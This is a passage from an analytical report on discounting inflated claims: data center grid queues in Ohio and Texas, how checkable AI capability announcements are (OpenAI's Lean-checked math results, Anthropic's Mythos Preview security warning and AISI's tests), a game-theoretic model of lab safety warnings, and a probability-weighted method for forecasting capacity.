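| 3 | 1,500 MW | 78% | $29 million |
| 4 | 2,000 MW | 87% | $17 million |
| 5 | 2,500 MW | 92% | $10 million |

The company should file all five requests and more if they are free, but stop at three if each carries a nonrefundable $25 million fee. The queues would still hold three times what it plans to build, so a fee can reduce duplicates without eliminating them.

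Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many "phantom" requests in Texas to hyperscalers shopping around in this way. Developers competing for the same tenant also add to the total, because each files a request but only one will get the tenant.

Requests are often too large as well as too numerous. When requests are free, a developer can ask for more power than it needs at no cost, whereas if it asks for too little, it may have to rejoin the back of the queue later.

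### Ohio: from 30 gigawatts to 5.6

AEP Ohio, part of American Electric Power (AEP), is the state's largest utility. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2025 the utility had stopped accepting new data centers because 50 customers had requested a total of 30 gigawatts. All its existing customers together use 8 to 10.5 gigawatts at their peak.

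In July 2025 the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium and introduce a tariff, a set of prices and terms, for data centers. Developers now had to pay a non-refundable fee for an engineering study to stay in the queue, and they couldn't sign a contract until the study was finished. Under the contract, customers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, and pay an exit fee if they leave early. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) notes that contracts under the company's new tariffs can last 12 years or more.

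| Data center projects at AEP Ohio | Capacity |
|---|---|
| In the queue before the tariff | About 30 GW |
| Developer paid for a study, September 2025 | 13.0 GW |
| Developer signed a contract under the tariff, by February 2026 | 5.6 GW |
| Developer had signed a contract before the tariff | 12.2 GW |
| Total under contract | Almost 18 GW |

Developers representing more than half of the 30 gigawatts in the queue wouldn't pay for a study. Developers representing more than half of the studied capacity then dropped out when they saw the full terms, leaving 19% of the original queue.

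The headline drop makes demand look weaker than it is. Evans, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, reports that the utility expects all of the nearly 18 gigawatts, roughly twice its present peak, to come online by 2035. But two-thirds of it comes from contracts developers signed before the tariff. Those developers may have accepted easier terms, since AEP has raised its minimum charges since then.

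The 85% rule discourages exaggeration but leaves some room for it. A developer that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 500 pays for 850, or 70% more than it uses. But one that needs 850 can reserve 1,000, about 18% more than it needs, without paying extra under this rule.

### Did the utility inflate the first figure?

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes that the tariff cut demand from 30 gigawatts. Its president, Ryan Ausberger, told Evans that the number was "always AEP's speculative claim to the media" and that the company had never used it as a planning forecast. If he is right, much of the fall shows only that the starting figure was too high.

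AEP's own documents partly support this. In a September 2025 presentation to PJM, the regional grid operator, AEP put the queue at 38 gigawatts, not 30. It based its forecast on the 13 gigawatts whose developers had paid for studies, and multiplied that by the tariff's 85% to get 11.1 gigawatts. The 85% is a billing rule, and AEP had not measured how much power such customers use.

The manufacturers have a stronger complaint about AEP's forecast. Applying the same 85% to the 5.6 gigawatts of signed contracts gives 4.8 gigawatts, 6.3 less than AEP had told PJM to expect, but Ausberger said AEP still hadn't reduced its forecast. PJM uses forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to pay for in advance, so customers may already be paying for power plants to serve data centers that nobody will build.

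Both sides had something to gain. A long queue strengthened AEP's case for the tariff, and utilities generally earn a return on the lines they build. The manufacturers' association has an energy group that had supported a rival settlement, along with Amazon's data center company, Google and Microsoft. The association is now challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court because it fears the utility could single out another industry next.

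The fall from 13 to 5.6 gigawatts is better evidence about developers than the fall from 30 to 13, because everyone counted in the 13 had already paid something. Even so, some may have left because AEP didn't expect these projects to start drawing power until 2031, which is too late for a company that needs a campus in 2028.

### How Texas turned 100 megawatts into 27.6

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Under rules that followed a 2023 state law, it had to plan for projects without a signed connection agreement if an officer of the local utility vouched for them in a letter. The developer itself didn't have to commit to anything.

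In 2025 Texas utilities forecast peak demand of 218 gigawatts for 2031. Among projects expected by 2030, the number with only an officer's letter had risen from 92 to 281 in a year. Some of that increase came from better reporting, since 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey, up from seven the year before.

ERCOT compared earlier requests with what had happened and found two large gaps, which Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) describe in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*:

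- Data centers due to open in 2022–2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested.
- Of the load that had only an officer's letter and was due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

ERCOT applied both percentages to data centers that had only a letter. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives the example of a 100-megawatt request:

100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% ≈ 27.6 MW

With the regulator's approval, ERCOT used this method to plan transmission lines, and the forecast for 2031 fell to 150–156 gigawatts.

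Neither the 49.8% nor the 27.6% is the chance that a planned Texas data center will be built. The 49.8% compares power drawn with power requested, so it would be about the same if every data center opened and used half its request, or if half of them opened and used all of it. Some of the gap may close later, because a new data center can take years to fill with computers.

The 55.4% depends heavily on the cutoff date. A project due in December 2024 that opened in March 2025 would count as completely missing. ERCOT found that large projects due in 2022–2024 were about 220 days late on average. Many of the projects that missed the cutoff may therefore have opened later.

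ERCOT can count the same shortfall twice when it multiplies the two percentages. For example, a finished data center that has switched on only half of its computers could lower both. The percentages are also based on projects from before most of the boom, when the sites and the queue were much smaller.

ERCOT itself changed the discounts according to what it needed the forecast for. This is how it would count a data center that had requested 100 megawatts:

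| Forecast | Signed contract | Officer's letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own forecast, 2025 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| ERCOT's first adjustment, April 2025 | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Approved version for planning lines, June 2025 | 100 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Forecast of ERCOT's income from fees | 49.8 MW | 10 MW |

The last row comes from a forecast of energy sold over time, so its figures are only equivalents. Overestimating demand would have left ERCOT short of money, so it estimated its income cautiously and cut projects with only a letter to 20% instead of 55.4%. A transmission planner has to worry about building too little, so anyone who reuses one of these percentages should check what ERCOT used it for.

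### A forecast that its own publisher doubted

A year later the problem was much larger. In April 2026 ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast that demand would reach 367,790 megawatts in 2032, more than four times the record of 85,508 set in August 2023. State rules required ERCOT to file the forecast using information from utilities. In the same news release, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said ERCOT believed the forecast was "higher than expected future load growth".

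Readers could test the forecast before 2032. It also put the peak for summer 2026 at 112 gigawatts, while ERCOT's own projection was 90.5 to 98, according to Utility Dive. On July 22, demand reached a record 91.3 gigawatts, about 20 gigawatts below the preliminary forecast made only months before that summer.

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the Public Utility Commission of Texas two options for correcting the forecast. One was to apply a new average realization rate to all projects, based on how many computing projects due by March 2026 had been connected. The other was to count only projects that passed Batch Zero, a new process for screening which projects were ready. ERCOT recommended the screening, partly because it would produce a plan for transmission lines, and the commission agreed in June.

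The new total was due in August, but it depends on the final screening results, which are late. On July 29 Vegas told state senators to expect about 175,000 megawatts by 2032, as Cobler reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (2026). That would still be nearly double July's record, but it is less than half the preliminary figure and cuts the expected growth above the record by about 70%.

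### What Batch Zero asks for

Batch Zero grew out of Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law that covers new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. The law requires a study fee of at least $100,000, which is trivial for a gigawatt campus. Most projects also had to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, by July 24, 2026, according to Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*.

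Developers must also show that they control the site. A deed, a lease or an option to buy is enough, and an option can be much cheaper. Developers also have to disclose any substantially similar request, a rule meant to catch duplicates. An industry submission to ERCOT, *PGRR Comments* (2026), proposed limiting this rule to requests within Texas, in line with the law. A developer would then not have to disclose a similar request in Ohio.

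Projects that want guaranteed capacity without another study must meet tougher conditions. Depending on how a project qualifies, its developer may have to declare that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed binding contracts with builders and confirmed a customer. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders and bank statements to check these declarations, and it plans to inspect some sites (ERCOT, 2026).

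ERCOT sorts the projects that qualify into two groups. "Base load" is far enough along to get its full allocation, while "studied load" gets whatever ERCOT finds that the grid can support. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave the preliminary totals as of July 28:

| Status | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, group undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
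| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Excluded, no technical model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

About 205 of nearly 500 gigawatts were eligible, around twice what ERCOT had expected in June. The projects with no qualifying study were twice as large on average as those eligible as base load. Inflated early requests could explain this difference, but newer AI campuses also tend to be larger than older ones, and base load can include sites that are already running.

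These exclusions are weaker evidence about the effect of requiring payment than the Ohio figures. By far the largest group of projects was excluded for lacking a suitable study, and the next largest because the developer hadn't submitted a computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. Some eligible projects may still be excluded because of their models, since only about 18% of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed by August were acceptable at first. Of 41 requests for exceptions to the rules, 21 concerned the study requirement and 10 the financial security, though developers who couldn't pay may not have asked for an exception.

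The queue kept growing while Texas wrote the new rules. At 226 gigawatts, it was nearly four times its level a year earlier, according to Energy Central. By August 2026 it had reached about 474 gigawatts. Some developers may have hurried to file before the terms became stricter.

On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection. ERCOT paused the study and stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency sites approval to switch on. Seventeen of these projects, with a combined eventual peak demand of 6.6 gigawatts, had completed every other step and were due to connect by the end of 2026. Their delay is unrelated to whether the developers were serious, so counting them as failures would be a mistake.

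On September 3 ERCOT sent utilities its provisional decisions, but its public notice, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), gave no totals. Projects can still lose their place if they fail the audit. ERCOT is due to report the audit's results on December 10, 2026, and to finish the wider study by April 2027. Even then, a place in Batch Zero won't guarantee that anyone builds the data center.

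Comparing the queue with what is already running exaggerates the problem. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's figures, compares 439 gigawatts of requests with 3.9 gigawatts operating in March 2026, a ratio of 0.9%. Most of those requests were for later years, so 0.9% is not the share of requests that get built. By then, ERCOT had approved only about 9 gigawatts to switch on, and some of those sites were probably still adding load.

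### Serious developers and rich ones

The Texas security probably screens partly for seriousness and partly for wealth. A finished campus costs $30–60 billion per gigawatt, so security of $50 million per gigawatt is less than 0.2% of the total, and a large company would hardly notice it. In a boom even a speculator might pay it, as the deposit model showed. Some developers can provide a bank's letter of credit instead of cash. If the bank charges 1% a year, a company with good credit would pay $500,000 a year per gigawatt, but the bank might ask a small developer to deposit the full $50 million first.

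Ohio's minimum bills are a better test of seriousness because they cost a customer much more if the data center is never built. At an illustrative price of $10 per kilowatt per month, a customer that reserved a gigawatt and used none of it would owe $102 million a year. The minimum would add nothing to the bill of a customer that used the full gigawatt. But a developer would still need enough money, or a strong enough tenant, to convince the utility that it could pay.

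Microsoft and Google backed the competing settlement, which suggests that AEP's terms were a burden even for rich companies. They would probably have welcomed the tariff if it had mainly protected them from poorer rivals.

Large commitments have continued since the tariff took effect. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted load from large customers across all its territories had risen 22% to 84 gigawatts by October 2026, mostly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing the data center, which is nearly twice as large as all the load developers had signed for under AEP Ohio's tariff by February.

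At $30–60 billion per gigawatt, SoftBank's Ohio AI project would cost between $310 billion and $620 billion, so the contract doesn't show that SoftBank has the money to finish it. The project also depends on new high-voltage lines and about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants. PJM was still only planning to study the project in mid-October, Howland reported in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (2026).

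The best way to tell what a fee has screened out would be to follow the projects that dropped out. AEP's totals don't show what became of the 7.4 gigawatts whose developers paid for a study and then didn't sign. If those sites are still empty in a few years, the tariff probably removed speculators. If larger companies have bought them, it may have removed developers who were serious but short of money. Some of the requests may also have been duplicates, so a serious developer could have dropped its Ohio request and built the same campus in another state.

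## Judging claims about what a model can do

Claims about what AI models can do are often much quicker to check than claims about data centers. It will take years to learn what became of the Ohio sites whose developers dropped out of the queue, and a company can't prove today that it will open a campus in 2028. But if its model has solved a famous mathematics problem, it can publish the solution the same day. If a company could easily prove a claim and doesn't, that is evidence against the claim.

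### What silence reveals

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyze sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Suppose AI developers have models that would score between 0 and 100 on some test, with every score equally likely, and investors value a developer at $1 million for each point they expect its model to score. If nobody publishes a score, investors expect 50, so every developer with more than 50 gains by publishing. The developers that stay silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling, and it means investors are right to assume the lowest score for any developer that stays silent.

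The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a developer says only that its model scored "above 60", investors should assume the score was barely above 60, because a developer with a 75 would have said so. A developer that used to publish results on ten tests and now publishes eight probably did badly on the two it dropped.

This reasoning depends on three conditions. Developers have to tell the truth, which is why *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* ties the result to strong laws against fraud. Investors have to know that the developer ran the test. Publishing has to be free. If it costs $10 million, developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and if it costs more than $50 million, all developers stay silent.

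The main drawback of publishing a score is often that it helps rivals, and developers with the best models may have the most to lose. Suppose rivals ignore scores up to 80 but respond to anything higher in a way that costs the developer $60 million. Developers whose models score above 80 then stay silent, and so do those with scores below about 43. Nearly a third of the silent developers have models in the top fifth, so investors who assumed the worst about everyone who stayed silent would be badly wrong about them.

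### Five kinds of evidence

Capability claims differ a lot in how easily an outsider can check them. This table runs roughly from the hardest to fake to the easiest:

| Evidence | How an outsider can check it | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof code | The code may prove something other than the headline result |
| Public release | Use the model | A few impressive examples may not be typical |
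| Outside test | Read the tester's report | The test may cover a different skill or an older version |
| Company benchmark | Repeat the test, if the questions and the model are public | The company chooses the test, the settings and which results to publish |
| Executive's forecast | Wait | The speaker can revise the date |

Some claims belong lower in the table than they first appear to. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of research problems chosen by outside mathematicians. An OpenAI researcher wrote that the model had solved two of them and later, "in our estimation", at least three more. But OpenAI was grading its own answers, and its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, so the result was closer to a company benchmark than to an outside test.

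### Ten problems that other people had already solved

In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced progress on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the GPT-5 model had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

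Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Sellke's wording was accurate because it described the problems' status on the website, but Weil's implied that nobody had solved them. Weil deleted the post. Finding solutions that a specialist had missed was still useful.

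OpenAI was more careful after that. When it announced a solution to an 80-year-old problem in May 2026, it also published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs of the results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

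### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. None of the three came with Lean code.

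About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post recommends first checking that the theorem in the code is the same as the theorem in the paper. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this as a statement but reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept the proof as well.

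In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and described the files only as Lean code that went with the papers.

Some statements are much easier to check than others. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). By contrast, the AI company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The code can also be hard to run. Anthropic's Lean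 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could run it only after Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine.

OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which companies often leave out. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. Without the 4,000 figure, readers couldn't have told whether the model usually succeeds or fails. OpenAI was less clear about its method, and provided the prompts it used for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but the zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure and may have taken far more.

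Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught the mistake of October 2025, because the ten Erdős solutions were correct and a proof checker doesn't test whether a result is new or who found it first. The same problem came up in September 2026, when OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions that proof code could not settle about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

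### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, and that all the major operating systems and browsers were affected. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

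Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a $100 million shelter. Altman runs a competitor, so he had a reason to play the warning down. His complaint was also mostly about Anthropic's motive, and a warning that works as marketing can still be true.

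Outsiders could check very little at first. *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions* summarizes a Tom's Hardware analysis, which found that the claim of "thousands" relied on 198 cases that people had reviewed by hand. A sample of 198 can support an estimate in the thousands if the reviewers chose it at random, but not if they picked the clearest cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts but failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". In a later AISI test, a newer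 version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten.

With only ten attempts, chance could account for much of the difference between three successes and six. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI said it couldn't be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI was mainly testing whether the model could carry out attacks, while Anthropic's most striking claim was about the number of flaws found in real software.

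Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assessed the two abilities separately. At exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some skeptics saw little difference from GPT-5.5 because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

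The warning was right about a large advance in exploiting flaws, but the public evidence for a similar advance in finding them was weaker. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they may have spent more on looking for them. The model's reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

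Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026). By then, software makers had had two months to fix flaws, so the release doesn't show that the April warning was false.

### Why a warning can speed up a rival

Anthropic's competitors also heard the warning. Ding, whose model of safety warnings came up earlier in connection with research races, considers a laboratory that has proof its AI is dangerous. Publishing the proof lets defenders protect themselves. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory has made progress and might be worth chasing.

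In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that have such proof are advanced. If the rival speeds up its research, it loses 6, which includes the added risk of an accident. It also gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise, so it should speed up only if it thinks the laboratory has more than a 60% chance of being advanced.

An advanced laboratory loses 3 when a rival speeds up, while any other laboratory loses only 1. Suppose issuing a warning is worth 4 to any laboratory, and the cost of preparing it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would warn only when preparation cost less than 1, while the others would warn whenever it cost less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up wouldn't be worthwhile for the rival. If the rival never sped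 up, both kinds of laboratory would be equally likely to warn, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would be worthwhile.

In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories with proof of danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others issue a warning. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival has no preference between speeding up and not.

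A laboratory's silence is therefore poor evidence that its model is safe. Ding assumes that 20% of evaluations find a danger. If a laboratory says nothing, the chance that it has found one falls only to about 16%.

A government might try to get more warnings by rewarding them with money or legal protection. The results in Ding's example depend on the size of the subsidy:

| Subsidy per warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
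|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The change in risk is relative to a world with no warnings. Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a laboratory that warns only to prevent an accident wouldn't warn if it expected the warning to make one more likely. A moderate subsidy leads to additional useful warnings, but a large one makes the rival speed up so often that the warnings do more harm than good. In the first three rows, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so someone who studied only the published warnings wouldn't notice that the race had intensified.

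In the example, with a subsidy of 3.25, accident risk falls by more than six times as much when laboratories can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

These numbers illustrate the model and don't estimate real risks. The Mythos Preview case also differs from the model because Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning, directly telling rivals about its progress. Soon afterward, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the program had existed since February. Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

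### Admissions that hurt the speaker

A statement against the speaker's own interest usually deserves more belief than a boast. On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk said that his then-unreleased Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Suppose one in ten executives with a weaker model would admit it, while only one in 200 with an equal or better model would say so by mistake or out of modesty. The admission then makes the odds that the model is weaker 20 times higher.

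Musk also predicted that the next version, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. This prediction was in his interest, and his frankness about Grok 4.8 is not enough reason to believe it. The admission may have done him little harm, because customers would soon be able to compare the two models themselves, and Musk's company SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, also has Anthropic as a customer.

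OpenAI's mathematics release contained better examples. The company disclosed that its model had made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems, and it withdrew three papers within a day. It gained nothing obvious from either, so both make its other figures for the release more believable.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Discounting every claim can be as misleading as believing every claim. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts and repaired 14, about 2% of the total. A reader who remembered Weil's deleted post might have assumed that most of them were wrong too. But many of the manuscripts deserved less skepticism than the post because they came with proofs that a computer could check, while Weil had offered only an executive's word.

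Companies may also have more capable models than the ones they sell. OpenAI said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can check OpenAI's proofs without using the model, which makes them better evidence than a claim about a secret model, which could easily be a boast to investors. The proofs don't show how well the model does anything other than mathematics.

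Tests of public models therefore show only the minimum of what their developers can do. In April 2026, someone who looked only at public models would have missed the advance that Epoch AI later measured in Mythos Preview. Nine weeks after Anthropic's warning, a model of the same class was available to the public.

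## Turning announcements into a forecast

A forecaster who wants to know how much computing power AI companies will have by 2028 has to work from hundreds of announcements, many of them for projects that will never be built. Discounting each project separately and adding up the results is more accurate than applying one discount to the whole list. A single discount would count too little of the capacity planned for a hyperscaler's half-finished building and too much of the capacity planned for a speculator's empty field.

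### The calculation

The forecaster should start by removing duplicates, which *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes as an underappreciated source of unstable forecasts. Duplicates appear in public announcements as well as in grid requests. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed*, developers often announce projects in parallel to see which one gets permits and power fastest. Entries that share a location or a tenant may be the same campus. If a company is considering four sites for one campus, all four can stay on the list, but their probabilities must add up to no more than 1.

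The next step is to note how far each project has got and what kind of company is behind it. With that information, the forecaster chooses three numbers for each project:

- p, the probability that the developer will complete it
- s, the size factor, or the share of the announced capacity that will exist if the developer does complete it
- t, the share of that capacity that will be switched on by the forecast date

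The forecast is the sum over all projects:

expected capacity = Σ (announced megawatts × p × s × t)

Here is a list of three projects, with purely illustrative values for p and s. It leaves out the delay, so t is 1.

| Project | Announced | p | s | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's site, under construction | 1,000 MW | 0.9 | 0.95 | 855 MW |
| Newcomer's site, with a customer and a grid agreement | 1,000 MW | 0.5 | 0.8 | 400 MW |
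| Campus with neither | 5,000 MW | 0.05 | 0.3 | 75 MW |
| Total | 7,000 MW | | | 1,330 MW |

The expected capacity is 19% of what the three developers announced. The big campus accounts for 71% of the announced total but less than 6% of the expected total.

Now suppose the forecast is for the end of 2028, and t is 0.8 for the hyperscaler, 0.5 for the newcomer and 0.2 for the campus. The total falls to 684 + 200 + 15 = 899 megawatts, or 13% of the announced figure. The other 431 megawatts should arrive later.

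Typical construction times help with choosing t. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, and building a new data center for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. So if nobody has started work on a large site by December 2026, its t for the end of 2027 should be close to zero.

Energy planners already use versions of this calculation. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the California Energy Commission adjusts each request for capacity based on how confident it is in the project, how much of the capacity the customer will use, and how quickly the load will grow. Georgia Power uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for completion, size and delay to produce a range of totals.

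### Why the range should be wide

The 1,330 megawatts in the example is an average, and none of the possible outcomes is very close to it. If the three projects are independent, there is a 43% chance that only the hyperscaler finishes, which gives 950 megawatts, and a 43% chance that only the hyperscaler and the newcomer finish, which gives 1,750. A utility that built for 1,330 would have too much capacity in the first case and too little in the second. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) therefore models each project as a yes-or-no event at a fixed location. It doesn't estimate the probabilities, and it assumes that projects succeed or fail independently so that it can study this kind of uncertainty on its own.

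Project outcomes are correlated because projects depend on the same supply of transformers, the same lenders and the same few large customers. Suppose there are ten 1,000-megawatt projects, each with a 50% chance of completion. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that developers finish two or fewer is about 5%. Now suppose that credit is equally likely to be easy or tight, and that each project has an 80% chance of completion if credit is easy and a 20% chance if it is tight. Each project still has a 50% chance overall and the expected total is still 5,000 megawatts, but the chance that developers finish two or fewer rises to 34%.

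A forecaster without simulation software can calculate the sum several times, using a different set of probabilities for each scenario, such as a credit squeeze or a turbine shortage. Weighting the results by how likely each scenario is gives a more realistic range than adding a fixed margin to the average.

### Where the probabilities can come from

A forecast can draw on published gradings of projects. GlobalData, a research company, graded the projects in its construction database, and MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reported the results in June. Of 583 projects announced in 2025, 526 had not started construction. GlobalData rated the likelihood of going ahead as high for 6% of the 526, medium for 74% and low for 21%.

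To produce a forecast, these labels have to be turned into probabilities. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 10%, the forecast depends almost entirely on the value chosen for "medium". At 25%, about 26% of the projects would go ahead, and at 70%, about 59% would. The grades also cover only whether construction will start, which is more likely than that it will finish. And the percentages are shares of projects, so a small server hall counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

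GlobalData was tracking $2.3 trillion of data center projects worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and 68% of that value was still in planning or earlier, according to its *Project Insight*. This breakdown helps sort projects by stage, but it doesn't show what share of projects at each stage developers eventually finish.

Analysys Mason, a consulting firm, has a "hype index" for countries in the Asia–Pacific region. The index is the capacity developers have announced divided by the new capacity the firm expects within five years, so an index of 2 corresponds to a realization rate of 50%. The firm considers an index of about 2 reasonable because developers build large sites in phases, and it puts Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and India well above that. The three projects in the example have an index of 5.3.

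The index is less useful than it looks because its denominator is Analysys Mason's own forecast. Dividing a country's announced capacity by the index just gives that forecast back. The firm hasn't shown how its earlier forecasts compared with what developers built, and it sells advice to investors who worry about hype.

Other sources also arrive at about half. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts announced worldwide and expects more than 100 gigawatts of new capacity in the next five years. TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* cites a study by the Uptime Institute, which researches and certifies data centers. The study found that half of planned data centers either won't be built or will take longer than many expect. The agreement is partly a coincidence, and neither figure can serve as p, because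 TechInsights' forecast leaves out anything that opens after five years and Uptime's half includes projects that are merely slow.

A better method would be to follow every project announced in one region in one year, as ERCOT did with earlier, mostly smaller sites in Texas. Even a careful count leaves a lot of uncertainty when the sample is small. If developers finished 6 of 20 similar projects, the completion rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%.

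Since all of these numbers are uncertain, a forecaster should check which ones affect the total most. In the example, raising the newcomer's p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 160 megawatts, while raising the big campus's p from 0.05 to 0.2 adds 225. An afternoon spent finding out whether the campus has a customer would therefore probably improve the forecast more than a week spent refining the hyperscaler's 0.9.

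### How much a wrong discount matters

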